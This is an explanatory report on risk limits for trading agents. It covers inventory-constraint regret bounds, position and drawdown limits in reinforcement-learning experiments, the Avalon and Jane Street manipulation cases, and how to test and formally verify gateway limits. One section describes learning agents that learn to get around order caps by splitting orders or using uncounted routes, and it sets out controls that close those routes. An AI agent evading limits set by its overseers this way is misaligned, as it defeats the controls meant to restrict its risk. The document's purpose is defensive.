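In *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints*, Maran, Restelli and Stradi (2026) prove that in some markets no algorithm can avoid the cost of a tight inventory limit. An experiment could not show this, because a better algorithm than those tested might avoid the cost.

In their model, one buyer and one seller arrive in each round, each wanting to trade one unit. The market maker posts a bid and an ask. The seller accepts if the bid is high enough, the buyer accepts if the ask is low enough, and either trade can happen without the other. Regret is the revenue the market maker loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best fixed pair of prices that balances purchases and sales on average. If its inventory must always stay between $-H$ and $H$ units, they show that in one particular market its expected regret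 is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge \frac{T}{720H} \quad \text{when } T \ge 144H^2$$

If the limit grows in proportion to $T^\beta$, with $\beta$ below one half, the regret must grow at least in proportion to $T^{1-\beta}$. This is true even for a market maker that knows exactly how likely buyers and sellers are to accept each price, so the loss does not come from having to learn.

The proof uses a market in which half of all sellers accept a bid of 0.1 and half of all buyers accept an ask of 0.9. These are the best prices, and they earn an average of 0.9 × ½ − 0.1 × ½ = 0.4 a round. In a quarter of the rounds the market maker buys without selling, and in another quarter it sells without buying. Its inventory is therefore a random walk, which takes about $2H^2$ rounds on average to go from zero to a limit of $H$ units in either direction, or about 200 rounds when the limit is 10 units.

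The market maker then has to do something other than post its best prices. A simple strategy is to stop bidding at the upper limit and stop offering at the lower one. While it isn't bidding, it earns 0.45 a round, because it makes sales without paying for purchases. While it isn't offering, it loses 0.05 a round. It spends equal time at each limit, so it averages 0.2 a round there, half its usual revenue. In the long run it is at one of the limits for a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the time, which makes its average loss

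$$\frac{1}{2H} \times 0.2 = \frac{0.1}{H} \text{ per round}$$

The table applies this to a million rounds, in which the best prices would earn 400,000.

| Inventory limit | Time spent at a limit | Loss with the simple strategy | Share of revenue | Minimum loss from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100,000 | 25% | 1,389 |
| 5 | 10% | 20,000 | 5% | 278 |
| 10 | 5% | 10,000 | 2.5% | 139 |
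| 50 | 1% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 28 |

The theorem's minimum loss is much lower than the simple strategy's loss, and the best possible strategy's loss lies between the two. Doubling the limit halves the loss in both columns.

The exponents describe how the minimum loss grows with the number of rounds. If the limit stays fixed, the minimum loss grows at least 16-fold when the number of rounds grows 16-fold. If the limit grows with the fourth root of the number of rounds ($\beta = 1/4$), the same increase in rounds doubles the limit, and the minimum loss grows only eightfold. Once the limit is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the random walk rarely exceeds it. Maran and colleagues give an algorithm that uses information from the order book to keep both its inventory and its regret to that order, apart from logarithmic factors.

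The model leaves out the reason for having an inventory limit. Buyers and sellers draw their valuations from the same distributions in every round, so the price never trends and a large inventory is not dangerous. The theorem gives a cost that the limit may impose, and a firm has to weigh it against the losses the limit would prevent in a falling market.

### Closing the position at the end of trading

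Many firms also require traders to end the day with little or no inventory. Cheridito and Weiss measured the cost of such a rule for their learning market maker. The agent traded for ten minutes, made a decision every 30 seconds and could have up to 2 or 20 lots (the smallest tradable units) in new and waiting orders. At the end, it had to close any remaining position with a market order.

The agent trained in three simulated markets. The first had only random traders. The second added tactical traders, who respond to an imbalance between bids and asks and cause sudden price jumps. The third also had strategic traders, who follow a smoothed version of the same signal and cause longer trends. Three simple rules that quote at or near the best prices served as baselines. The table shows average cash flows over 10,000 test episodes, in ticks per lot of capacity.

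| Market | Lots | Learning agent | Best simple rule | Order volume cancelled | Cost of closing fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders | 2 | 6.03 | 4.83 | 25% | 0.41 |
| Random traders | 20 | 4.66 | 4.26 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Plus tactical traders | 2 | 9.11 | 5.47 | 36% | 0.39 |
| Plus tactical traders | 20 | 5.68 | 2.88 | 47% | 0.51 |
| Plus strategic traders | 2 | 8.55 | 3.95 | 41% | 0.60 |
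| Plus strategic traders | 20 | 4.99 | 2.05 | 56% | 0.57 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment without the agent's usual penalty for holding inventory. Cheridito and Weiss trained one agent that had to close its whole position and another that could keep up to half its capacity (10 lots for a 20-lot agent). Having to close the whole position reduced average cash flow by 4% to 10%.

This saving is overstated because the agent that kept its inventory valued it at the mid-price, although selling it would cost at least half the spread. A firm that keeps the position overnight will pay that cost the next day unless it can sell with a limit order.

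The test also doesn't capture the benefit of closing, because the rule protects against price changes after the close and the test ends there. The standard deviation of the cash flows was only slightly lower with full closing, for example 3.55 instead of 3.73 in the market with strategic traders and 2 lots. To measure the benefit of such a limit, a firm has to continue the simulation until the next morning.

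The soft penalty, by contrast, acted throughout the episode. With random traders and 2 lots, it lowered the average cash flow from 7.95 to 6.03 and the standard deviation from 8.20 to 2.81. Comparing averages alone would show the 24% loss but not the reduction in variability.

The agent also relied on cancelling orders, and did so more as the other traders became better informed. It cancelled 25% to 56% of the volume it placed, because an order left at an old price was likely to trade just before the market moved against it. Even the highest rate gives an order-to-trade ratio by volume of only about 2.5, counting the cancelled volume. Cheridito and Weiss never limited cancellations, so their results don't show how much money the agent would lose without them.

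### Position and drawdown limits in other experiments

The same limit can reduce one agent's performance much more than another's. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave a market maker an inventory limit that depended on a forecast of the market's direction. The limit was 800 units when the forecast showed a strong trend and 400 otherwise, and the agent used market orders to close positions that exceeded the limit or went against the forecast. They tested the limit on Chinese stock-index data, with and without a second component that taught the agent from examples computed using future prices.

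| Agent | Profit, in thousands | Average position, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99 | 378 |
| Basic, with limits | 68 | 74 |
| With teacher | 108 | 244 |
| With teacher and limits | 109 | 81 |

The limits cut the average position by about 80% in the basic agent and by two-thirds in the agent with the teacher. They reduced the basic agent's profit by 31% but had almost no effect on the other agent's. An agent that already trades well may be able to earn the same profit with smaller positions. However, the limits were introduced together with the forecast, so this experiment cannot show what a fixed limit would have done.

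*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) added a filter on news signals, a reward penalty and a circuit breaker that forces the agent to sell. Together, the three reduced the maximum drawdown from 58.37% to 56.09% while raising returns. The improvement is small, and any one of the three could have produced it.

Varying one limit at a time is more informative. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the maximum drawdown limit from 5% to 20% and then removed it. Without the limit, the agent had high returns but a lower Sharpe ratio. Limits in the middle of the range gave the best balance.

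*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) also varied the largest position a language-model agent could take. A 20% cap produced a return of 0.243, with the lowest volatility and smallest drawdown of the settings tested. A 50% cap raised the return to 0.459, but fewer orders filled, and at worse prices. Switching off all risk controls gave a return of 0.468 and raised the average number of rejected orders from 22 to 62. The market was synthetic, and the Sharpe ratio of 7.9 under the 50% cap is far above what a real trading firm could expect, so the direction of these changes is more useful than their size.

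Penalties can also reduce returns. In Duong and Huynh's single run, an agent with a fixed drawdown penalty had a maximum drawdown of 9.51%, compared with 34.10% for holding the fund. But it earned only 5.91% over three years, while their method earned 27.62% with a drawdown of 18.47%. Neither agent had a hard drawdown limit.

An unconstrained agent is sometimes the wrong comparison. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to follow a client's rules about how much of a portfolio may be in stocks, bonds and commodities under different market conditions. For example, at least 40% must be in stocks in a rising market, but no more than 30% in a crisis. Without a mask or shield, the agent broke the rules on 4.8% of test days, compared with 33.4% for an agent trained with a penalty and 96% to 98% for unconstrained agents.

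If an agent that must keep a client's portfolio within permitted ranges earns less than an unconstrained one, the difference mostly measures what the client gave up by asking for a cautious portfolio. To judge the agent, the firm should compare it with other strategies that obey the same limits, such as a simple portfolio that keeps each holding at the middle of its range.

### When a limit improves results

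A limit cannot improve the score of a perfect optimizer, because every strategy the limit allows was already available. Real agents sometimes do better with a limit because they misjudge some orders, their reward ignores risk, or they have too little training to search all the options.

An agent is most likely to misjudge orders it has rarely tried. Suppose an order for 500 shares earns 10 on average and one for 5,000 shares earns 5. The agent's estimate is exact for the small order, but its estimate for the large one has an error with a standard deviation of 20. It will then choose the large order about 40% of the time and earn 8 on average. A cap of 500 shares raises that to 10. If the large order earned 12 on average instead, the agent would earn about 11.1 without the cap, so the cap would reduce its average earnings by 1.1. The cap is therefore most useful where the agent's estimates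 are poor and the forbidden orders are seldom much better than the allowed ones.

Tail risk matters when the agent's reward counts only average profit, because the agent will then double its position for a tiny expected gain, even if this doubles its losses in a crash. A position limit prevents this, and no one has to decide how much the reward should penalize risk. The average result may get slightly worse, as it did for Borjigin and He's shielded agent.

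A smaller set of actions also makes training easier, as masks did in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, but this advantage can shrink with more training. A limit that removes good orders along with bad ones can therefore seem to help in a short experiment but reduce performance in a longer one.

The three agents from the beginning of this section can help a firm distinguish these causes. If the retrofitted agent has a better average result than the free one, the free agent was probably misjudging the orders that the limit blocks. If only the adapted agent is better, the limit probably made training easier, and the firm should check whether the free agent catches up with longer training. If the averages are no better but the worst days improve, the limit is reducing a risk that the reward doesn't account for.

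## Splitting orders to get around a limit

A firm that caps orders at 500 shares usually wants to limit how much it can lose or how far its trading can move the price. An agent can obey the cap and still build a large position by sending ten orders of 500 shares each. It can learn to do this without intending to evade the rule, because if larger positions earn more, training will favor any permitted way of building them.

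### The shadow price of a cap

The shadow price of a cap is the profit the agent would gain if the firm raised the cap by one unit. Suppose an agent expects to earn, in dollars,

$$\pi(q) = 0.10\,q - 0.00005\,q^2$$

from buying $q$ shares, where the second term reflects the agent's own effect on the price. The next share is then worth

$$\pi'(q) = 0.10 - 0.0001\,q$$

so without a cap the agent buys 1,000 shares. With a cap of 500, one more share would earn 5 cents, which is the shadow price.

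Now suppose the agent can get the same exposure in a way the cap does not count, at an extra cost of 2 cents a share. It will do so as long as the next share is worth more than 2 cents, which is until it holds 800 shares in total.

| Cap | Shadow price, in cents | Shares counted | Shares not counted | Total | Profit, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 700 | 3 | 700 | 100 | 800 | 46 |
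| 500 | 5 | 500 | 300 | 800 | 42 |
| 300 | 7 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 38 |

Tightening the cap from 700 to 300 costs the agent 8 dollars but does not reduce its total position. A cap of 700 that counted every share would restrict the agent more than the cap of 300 does.

When a firm closes one route around a limit, the agent will switch to another if that route is worthwhile. If the firm with the 500-share cap closes the route that costs 2 cents and another costs 4 cents, the agent will use the 4-cent route. Its total will fall from 800 shares to 600, which is still above the cap.

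There is little evidence that learning agents find such substitutes in real or simulated markets, and most of it is indirect. Agents have learned profitable round trips without a model of how their orders move prices, so they can discover strategies that nobody described to them. Nandi and colleagues' automated search found order schedules just outside their detection rules, but they had built it to look for them. Borjigin and He's agent exceeded its volume cap once they switched off the shield, which suggests that the cap still had a shadow price after training. However, the cap covered both exchanges the agent could use, so it had no uncounted route to find.

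An agent can learn only the workarounds that its simulator and permissions allow. An agent that trades one stock on one exchange from one account can still split its orders over time, but it cannot switch to options or a second account. Removing permissions an agent does not need is therefore an easy defense.

### Four routes and their controls

| Route | What a narrow check counts | Control that closes the route |
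|---|---|---|
| Smaller orders | The size of each order | A cumulative limit on the parent order |
| Several venues | Orders on one exchange | A firm-wide count |
| Several accounts or agents | One account's position | A total for each beneficial owner |
| Related instruments | Shares only | A limit on total exposure |

For smaller orders, ESMA expects firms to apply size and value limits to both the parent and the child orders, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. The last check would catch a faulty program that keeps sending child orders after the parent is complete, as Knight's router did.

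A market-making agent has no parent order, so the firm needs to limit a running total instead, such as the shares bought in the past hour. The agent can get around a short window's limit by waiting, so the firm also needs to limit the agent's position.

The firm-wide count is the gateway's check on holdings and open orders, applied to every exchange and broker the firm uses.

The beneficial owner of an account is whoever ultimately gains or loses from it, whatever name is on it. To find accounts with the same owner, a broker can compare their funding, their contact details and the people who control their trading. Within a firm, the gateway's total across all agents similarly counts their trading together. This total matters most for agents that learned from the same data, because they may respond to the same signal by buying the same stock.

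Related instruments are harder to add up, because an option on 100 shares does not carry the same risk as 100 shares. The usual conversion factor is the option's delta, the change in its price when the share price rises by one. A call option, which gives the right to buy at a set price, has a delta between 0 and 1. A call contract on 100 shares with a delta of 0.5 counts as 50 shares.

### Five times the cap without a rejection

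A firm wants to own no more than 1,000 shares of a stock, or the equivalent. It has three checks. No order may exceed 500 shares, no account may buy more than 1,000 shares on one exchange, and no account may hold more than 20 option contracts. Its agents use two accounts and make the following purchases.

| Purchase | Exposure, in shares | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Account A, first exchange: two orders for 500 shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
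| Account A, second exchange: two orders for 500 shares | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Account B, first exchange: two orders for 500 shares | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Account B, second exchange: two orders for 500 shares | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Account A: 20 call contracts with a delta of 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Every order passes all three checks, and the firm ends up with five times the exposure it wanted.

An aggregate check extends the gateway's total to related instruments. Let $\delta_i$ be the delta of position $i$ (1 for a share), $m_i$ the number of shares per contract, $h_i$ the amount held and $o_i$ the amount in open orders that would increase the exposure. The total is

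$$E = \sum_i \delta_i\, m_i\,(h_i + o_i)$$

where the sum covers every account, exchange and instrument. A new order for $q$ units of instrument $j$ may leave only if

$$E + \delta_j\, m_j\, q \le L$$

With $L$ at 1,000, the first two orders pass. The check rejects the third because 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. It would also reject a single call contract, which adds 50.

Deltas change with the share price. If the stock rises and the delta of the calls goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the 20 contracts count as 1,800 shares instead of 1,000, although nobody has traded. A cautious firm can count each call it buys as the full 100 shares.

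A firm that owns 10,000 shares and holds options that cancel out their risk has a net position of about zero, but it could still move the price when it trades the shares or the options. It therefore needs a limit on its gross position as well as its net position.

Substitutes may be only roughly similar. An agent that has reached its limit in one bank's shares might buy another bank's, which usually rise and fall with them. A limit on all bank shares would cover this, but it would also block purchases that have nothing to do with the original limit. The less similar the instruments are, the more the firm has to rely on estimates of how their prices move together.

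### When slicing is lawful

Traders usually split orders for reasons other than getting around a limit. ESMA lists splitting large orders to improve execution as an ordinary example of algorithmic trading, but it also says that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order.

Child orders alone may not show whether an agent is splitting an order to get around a limit. Suppose a firm limits parent orders to 5,000 shares and child orders to 500. An agent with a parent order for 3,000 shares sends six child orders for 500 each, which is normal. Another agent proposes a parent order for 8,000 shares, the gateway blocks it, and the agent submits two parent orders for 4,000 each instead. Its child orders are also for 500 shares each, but together they add up to the 8,000-share trade that the gateway blocked.

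Projection can cause order splitting without any change in the policy. If a program trims an order from 800 shares to 500 and the policy still favors trading the other 300, the agent will order them at the next step. This is harmless if the cap is meant to slow trading, but it defeats a cap meant to limit the total.

To detect resubmitted orders, the firm can record each blocked order and add up the same owner's later orders in the same direction, including those in related instruments. It then alerts staff when the total reaches the blocked amount. Some alerts will be harmless, for example if risk managers have since approved a larger limit.

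Order sizes that cluster just below a cap are weaker evidence. The firm can run the agent in a simulator with caps of 500 and 1,000 shares. If the agent sends orders of about 400 shares under both caps, it is probably splitting orders to trade at better prices. If its orders grow with the cap, the cap determines how it splits them, and the firm should check that its total limits work.

### Avalon and Lek Securities

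The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) against the trading firm Avalon and its broker, Lek Securities, describes human traders who used several accounts, exchanges, brokers and instruments. Avalon was based in Kiev and reached US markets mainly through Lek, which was in New York. The SEC alleged that Avalon's traders layered orders hundreds of thousands of times between December 2010 and September 2016, using sub-accounts within the firm's main account.

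In February 2013 Lek introduced a control against layering. It counted a trader's buy and sell orders and blocked further orders on one side when the difference reached 10. Avalon complained, and within about two weeks Lek raised the threshold to 100 for Avalon's main account and 20 for each sub-account.

The control also worked only when the trader's genuine order was already in the book. In May 2013, for example, a trader placed 18 buy orders for IBM shares and then one order to sell 730 shares. The difference of 17 orders was well above the original threshold, but the false buy orders came first, so the control did not apply. A better control would have counted orders in any sequence, added up shares as well as orders, and kept the client from influencing its settings.

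Avalon charged its traders higher commissions for layering than for other strategies. The traders kept layering, which suggests it was worth more to them than the extra commission. In the same way, an agent keeps using a substitute that costs less than the limit's shadow price.

In July 2013 the Bats exchange told Lek that it had found 1,700 instances of layering in two days. Lek stopped sending Avalon's orders to Bats and sent them to other exchanges.

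The SEC also alleged a scheme that linked shares and options. On October 3, 2014, Avalon bought 32,549 shares of the shoe company Deckers in under nine minutes, about 70% of all trading in the stock during that time. The price rose 0.8%, which made put options cheaper, because puts gain value when the stock falls. Avalon then bought puts on 95,100 shares and sold its stock, pushing the price back down.

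Avalon lost $29,707 on the shares and made $54,640 on the put options, for a net profit of $24,933. The puts gained about $0.54 per share while the stock fell by about $1.16, so their delta was roughly −0.5. Even after adjusting for delta, the options position was almost 1.5 times the size of the stock position. A check on the shares alone would have found a trader losing money and missed that Avalon's combined position would profit from a fall in the stock.

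In early 2013, one of the people who controlled Avalon moved this strategy to another broker. That broker flagged it within a month, and the strategy returned to Lek.

In October 2019, a court entered final judgments against Lek and its chief executive, Sam Lek (SEC, 2019). They admitted the facts alleged and agreed to pay almost $2 million, and the firm accepted an independent compliance monitor, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2019). A jury found Avalon and the two men behind it liable for manipulation. The SEC put Avalon's profits from the two schemes at more than $25 million. Avalon and the two men each had to pay a $7.5 million penalty, which an appeals court upheld in June 2022 (SEC, 2022).

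### Jane Street in India

SEBI made similar allegations, on a much larger scale, against the US trading firm Jane Street in an interim order of July 3, 2025. The National Stock Exchange of India reproduced the order in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Jane Street denies the allegations, and no tribunal has yet ruled on whether they are true.

The case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. In the order's example, an option on two shares priced at 100 rupees each might cost 1 rupee one day before expiry and carry the same exposure as one share. At that ratio, a limit of 200,000 rupees on the price paid for options would allow 20 million rupees of exposure.

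On January 17, 2024, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 stocks in the index, measured by exposure. SEBI alleges that Jane Street took advantage of this difference. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., it bought shares and stock futures worth 4,370 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). It also built an options position equivalent to 32,115 crore, 7.3 times as much, that would gain if the index fell. It then sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss while the options gained value. It made a profit of 735 crore on Bank Nifty options that day.

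Together, these trades were a bet of about 27,700 crore on a fall, but anyone watching only the shares would have seen a large buyer.

SEBI also had to count several companies together. It first identified Jane Street's entities in India by the janestreet.com domain they gave when opening accounts, and treated four of them as one group. According to National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*, SEBI alleges that the group used an India-based company to get around restrictions on foreign investors.

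The evidence that Jane Street moved the index is mixed. The firm accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of trading in most of the stocks, and the index rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes, while the firm was buying. But the index had just opened more than 1,500 points below its previous close, so some of that rise could have been a rebound.

SEBI also added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. For ICICI Bank shares, which cost about 1,000 rupees, these differences added up to a rise of 1,653 rupees, while those for everyone else's trades added up to a fall of 1,659. Totals this large can arise when prices only alternate between the bid and the ask, because each purchase at the ask counts as a rise and the next sale at the bid counts as a fall. The totals show that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but they don't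 measure how much its buying raised the price.

Jane Street argues that the stocks rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It also says that surveillance reports by NSE and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

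Jane Street has asked for order logs that identify the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). On October 21, 2026, the tribunal heard both sides' final submissions on the request and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said it was still investigating. It had lifted a temporary trading ban after the firm deposited 4,843 crore rupees (about $503 million) in alleged unlawful gains. As of early October, the firm had not resumed trading in India.

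In February 2025, NSE warned Jane Street to avoid large exposures. SEBI says the group still had very large ones in May. Like a soft block, the warning did not stop any orders.

SEBI has since set hard limits based on exposure. Under its circular of September 1, 2025, an entity's index options position may not exceed 5,000 crore rupees net, or 10,000 crore gross in either direction, during the day. The net limit at the end of the day is 1,500 crore. SEBI measures these positions using deltas, and exchanges check them at least four random times a day, including once in the last 45 minutes of trading.

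The options position from January 2024 would have been more than six times the net limit for one entity. But four related companies with separate limits could hold 20,000 crore between them, so adding up positions by owner still matters. The limits also don't count the shares, so a firm has to add those to its own total.

Other traders may be using the same approach. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related entities of distorting prices with futures trades to profit from options on smaller stocks (*SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

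### What no single firm can see

Each broker and exchange records only part of a client's trading. To investigate Avalon, Bats had to combine the cancelled orders in its own book with trades elsewhere, which it traced to Lek by the broker's identification number. That method fails if the client places the false orders through one broker and the genuine orders through another. Direct Edge told Lek in November 2013 that Avalon appeared to be doing this.

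A consolidated audit trail collects records from all brokers and exchanges in one database. In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring one for US shares and listed options, but not futures. The trail links each customer's orders, changes, cancellations and trades across brokers, so a regulator can reconstruct an order-splitting scheme that no broker could detect alone. Firms generally report the day after they trade, so it helps regulators find misconduct but cannot block an order.

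Customer identifiers also do not reveal a hidden owner. Avalon's documents named only one of the two men who controlled it, while the other worked at Lek. Surveillance staff can look for accounts that repeatedly trade in the same pattern or share funding, but a match is only a reason to investigate.

SEBI has told India's exchanges to monitor Jane Street's positions until its investigation and any resulting proceedings end, according to NSE. A broker cannot see across the market as the exchanges can, and it cannot consult an audit trail before it sends an order. When an exchange complains about a client, the broker should therefore review that client's trading on every venue and stop the suspect orders everywhere during the review.

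## Testing that the limits hold

To test a limit, a firm or an examiner should start with the code that compares an order with the limit, because nothing else in the system can make the limit reliable if that code is wrong.

### Boundary tests and random orders

For a cap of 500 shares, the obvious tests are orders for 499, 500 and 501. The firm should also test zero, negative sizes, the largest number the program can store, and missing values. Many programs store a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and comparing NaN with 500 returns "false" whether the test is "greater than" or "at most". A check written as "block if size > 500" therefore lets a NaN order through, while "send only if size ≤ 500" blocks it. A check that only sets a maximum would also pass negative values, such as the −58 million that Citigroup's system displayed when a price was missing.

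Boundary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A randomized test generates long streams of orders, fills and cancellations and checks the rule after every event. The programmer has to write the rule into the test, because a gateway that sends 5,000 shares despite a cap of 500 does not crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. The test also needs its own record of holdings and open orders, or it will repeat the gateway's mistakes.

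Random test orders should cluster near the limits. If a fault affects one order size in a million, a million orders of uniformly random size have only a 63% chance of triggering it.

### Proving that no input gets through

A proof can cover every input at once. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The proofs build on existing fuzz tests, which feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Anthropic's language model Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The core of the Rocq proof checker verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks,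 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

A firm could use the same method to prove that a limit holds. It would write a test that passes any order and any account record to the gateway's check, followed by an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if the gateway sends an order over the cap. Proving that the assertion never fails would show that no input yields a forbidden order. The check is a few comparisons, so it should be easier to prove correct than most libraries.

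Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code matches the format's published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is closer to the kind of proof a limit needs, because it covers what the code does as well as whether it crashes.

The library proofs apply to a model of RISC-V chips running Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete program on x86 chips, which are much more widely used.

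### What a proof leaves open

The proof would still be valid if someone had typed 5,000 instead of 500 as the cap, if the account record showed no shares when the agent held 400, or if the rule itself were wrong, such as an inventory cap that ignores open orders. Regulation often does not settle what the right rule is. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) points out that regulators' guidelines for exchanges' matching programs are usually not a complete specification and are not guaranteed to be consistent.

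A specification can also be too weak. If it only forbids sending certain orders, a gateway that blocks everything satisfies it, so the firm must also prove that allowed orders pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much proofs of AI-written code cover. With one existing method, the proof checker accepted 99.1% of programs on a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what they should produce. In the paper's own system, every proof referred to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

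An impossible assumption makes any claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an AI that translated a wrong calculation, starting from $3^x = 5$, into a formal statement where $x$ had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the false result became provable. A proof about a gateway would be similarly empty if it assumed that agents never propose more than 500 shares.

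Sometimes the proof covers a simplified model instead of the program itself. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes such a proof for a check on account balances in the Monad blockchain. The developers first proved properties of a model of the check, and found a bug within a few weeks. They later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model, so those properties hold for the function too. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a method that takes less work: run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

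The firm can also check its tests by deliberately adding a bug to the limit code. If the tests still pass after someone removes open orders from the sum, the tests do not cover open orders.

### Two agents and one cap

The library proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, but a firm's agents can act simultaneously. Suppose a firm holds 40 shares under a cap of 100. Agent A reads the total and finds room for 60 more, and a moment later agent B does the same. Both then send orders for 60 shares, and if both orders fill, the firm owns 160.

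Two agents that share a limit can exceed it together even though each agent's check was correct when it ran. RTS 6 requires firms to count orders as soon as they are sent, but this does not prevent the breach if agent B reads the total before agent A's order is sent.

The solution is to reserve capacity before sending. Let $h$ be the firm's holdings, $R$ the capacity already reserved for buying, $q$ the size of the new order and $L$ the cap. The gateway tests whether

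$$h + R + q \le L$$

and, if so, adds $q$ to $R$ in the same indivisible step, so that no other request can come in between. A's request passes because 40 + 0 + 60 = 100, and $R$ becomes 60. B's request fails because 40 + 60 + 60 = 160.

When an order fills, the gateway moves the filled shares from $R$ to $h$. If 25 of A's 60 shares fill, the firm holds 65 and has 35 reserved, which still adds up to 100. A late report of a purchase therefore cannot make the gateway overestimate the room left. The gateway frees the other 35 shares only when the exchange confirms that it has cancelled or rejected them.

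Ordinary tests can easily miss the original fault. If two agents each send one order a second at a random moment, and each takes 10 microseconds between reading the total and sending, they overlap about once in 50,000 seconds, or roughly every two US trading days. An overlap breaks the cap only if the firm is already close to it. Agents trained on the same data will overlap more often.

A model checker can find the fault without waiting for it to happen. The designer describes the system in a language such as TLA+ and states that $h + R \le L$ must always be true. The checker then tries every possible order of the steps. Without reservations, A and B can interleave their reads and sends in six ways, and four of them break the cap. Wayne (2026) warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a correct design does not guarantee correct code, so the firm has to test the real system too.

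### Lost messages and restarts

For this test, the firm connects its gateway to a simulated exchange that delays, drops and repeats messages. The table lists faults to try.

| Fault | Mistake to look for | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement of an order for 60 shares | The gateway frees the 60 and sends the order again, so 120 may be live | Keep the reservation until the exchange reports the order's status |
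| The exchange repeats the report of a sale | The gateway subtracts the sale twice and creates false room | Count each trade's identification number once |
| 25 of 60 shares fill while a cancellation is on its way | The gateway frees all 60 | Free only the 35 that the exchange confirms as cancelled |
| The gateway restarts | It begins with no reservations | Save each reservation before sending, and reconcile with the exchange before accepting new orders |
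| Prices arrive late | The collar uses an old price | Block new orders when the price is too old |

A restart can also happen after the gateway saves a reservation but before it sends the order. The reserved capacity is then unavailable until the gateway reconciles its records. This may make the firm miss a trade, but it cannot break the cap.

Borjigin and He tested the shield with market data delayed by half a second and recorded no breaches. They explained that the delay does not affect the shield because the shield runs alongside the agent. But the shield's market data also arrives late, so the test could have missed breaches. A stricter test would compare each order with the market at the moment the order reached the exchange.

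RTS 6 requires conformance tests, which check that a firm's system works correctly with a trading venue's system. It also requires stress tests, and ESMA expects firms to show with reasonable assurance that their systems can process twice their highest trading volume of the past six months. Repeating the limit tests under that load makes sense because late data and lost messages are more likely then.

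### Retesting after small changes

ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls at least

- when they design and calibrate the controls, before deployment
- after a major change to an algorithm that contains the controls
- after an incident suggesting that the controls may not work as designed, or a major market change that could make them ineffective.

It also considers it good practice to test controls after every recalibration, before the new values go live, and to monitor their effectiveness afterward.

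The trading algorithm needs new tests after any material change. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change in the model's output.

Suppose a firm retrains its agent every night and each retraining raises the average order size by 1%. No single change looks important, but after 60 nights the average order is 82% larger. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous night's version, and use the same market situations for both. A rule that requires a full test after a 10% change would then trigger one after ten nights.

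### Reading the block counts

ESMA expects firms to use their counts of blocked orders when they review the controls, but the counts need some interpretation.

A limit that never triggers may be too loose, or it may not be connected to anything. Knight's $2 million limit could not stop orders, so its count of blocked orders would have been zero even on the worst day in the firm's history. A firm can check whether a limit is connected by sending an order that the limit should block. The order must be harmless if it gets through, so the firm should use a test exchange or one of the test instruments that some exchanges provide. If the gateway blocks the order, the limit is connected, and the firm can then check how far its real orders are from the threshold.

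If a limit triggers constantly, the policy is relying on it, which makes any flaw in the limit more dangerous. Suppose a limit misses one forbidden order in 10,000. If the agent proposes three forbidden orders a day, one will get through about every 13 years, but at 300 a day, one will get through about every 33 trading days.

The expected number of interventions also depends on where the limit is applied. A mask can normally remove options thousands of times a day. If the gateway enforces a slightly looser version of the same limit, it should almost never block that agent's orders, and a single block may mean that the mask has failed. The firm should also group repeated attempts, because 600 blocks in a minute may be one rejected order that the agent kept resending.

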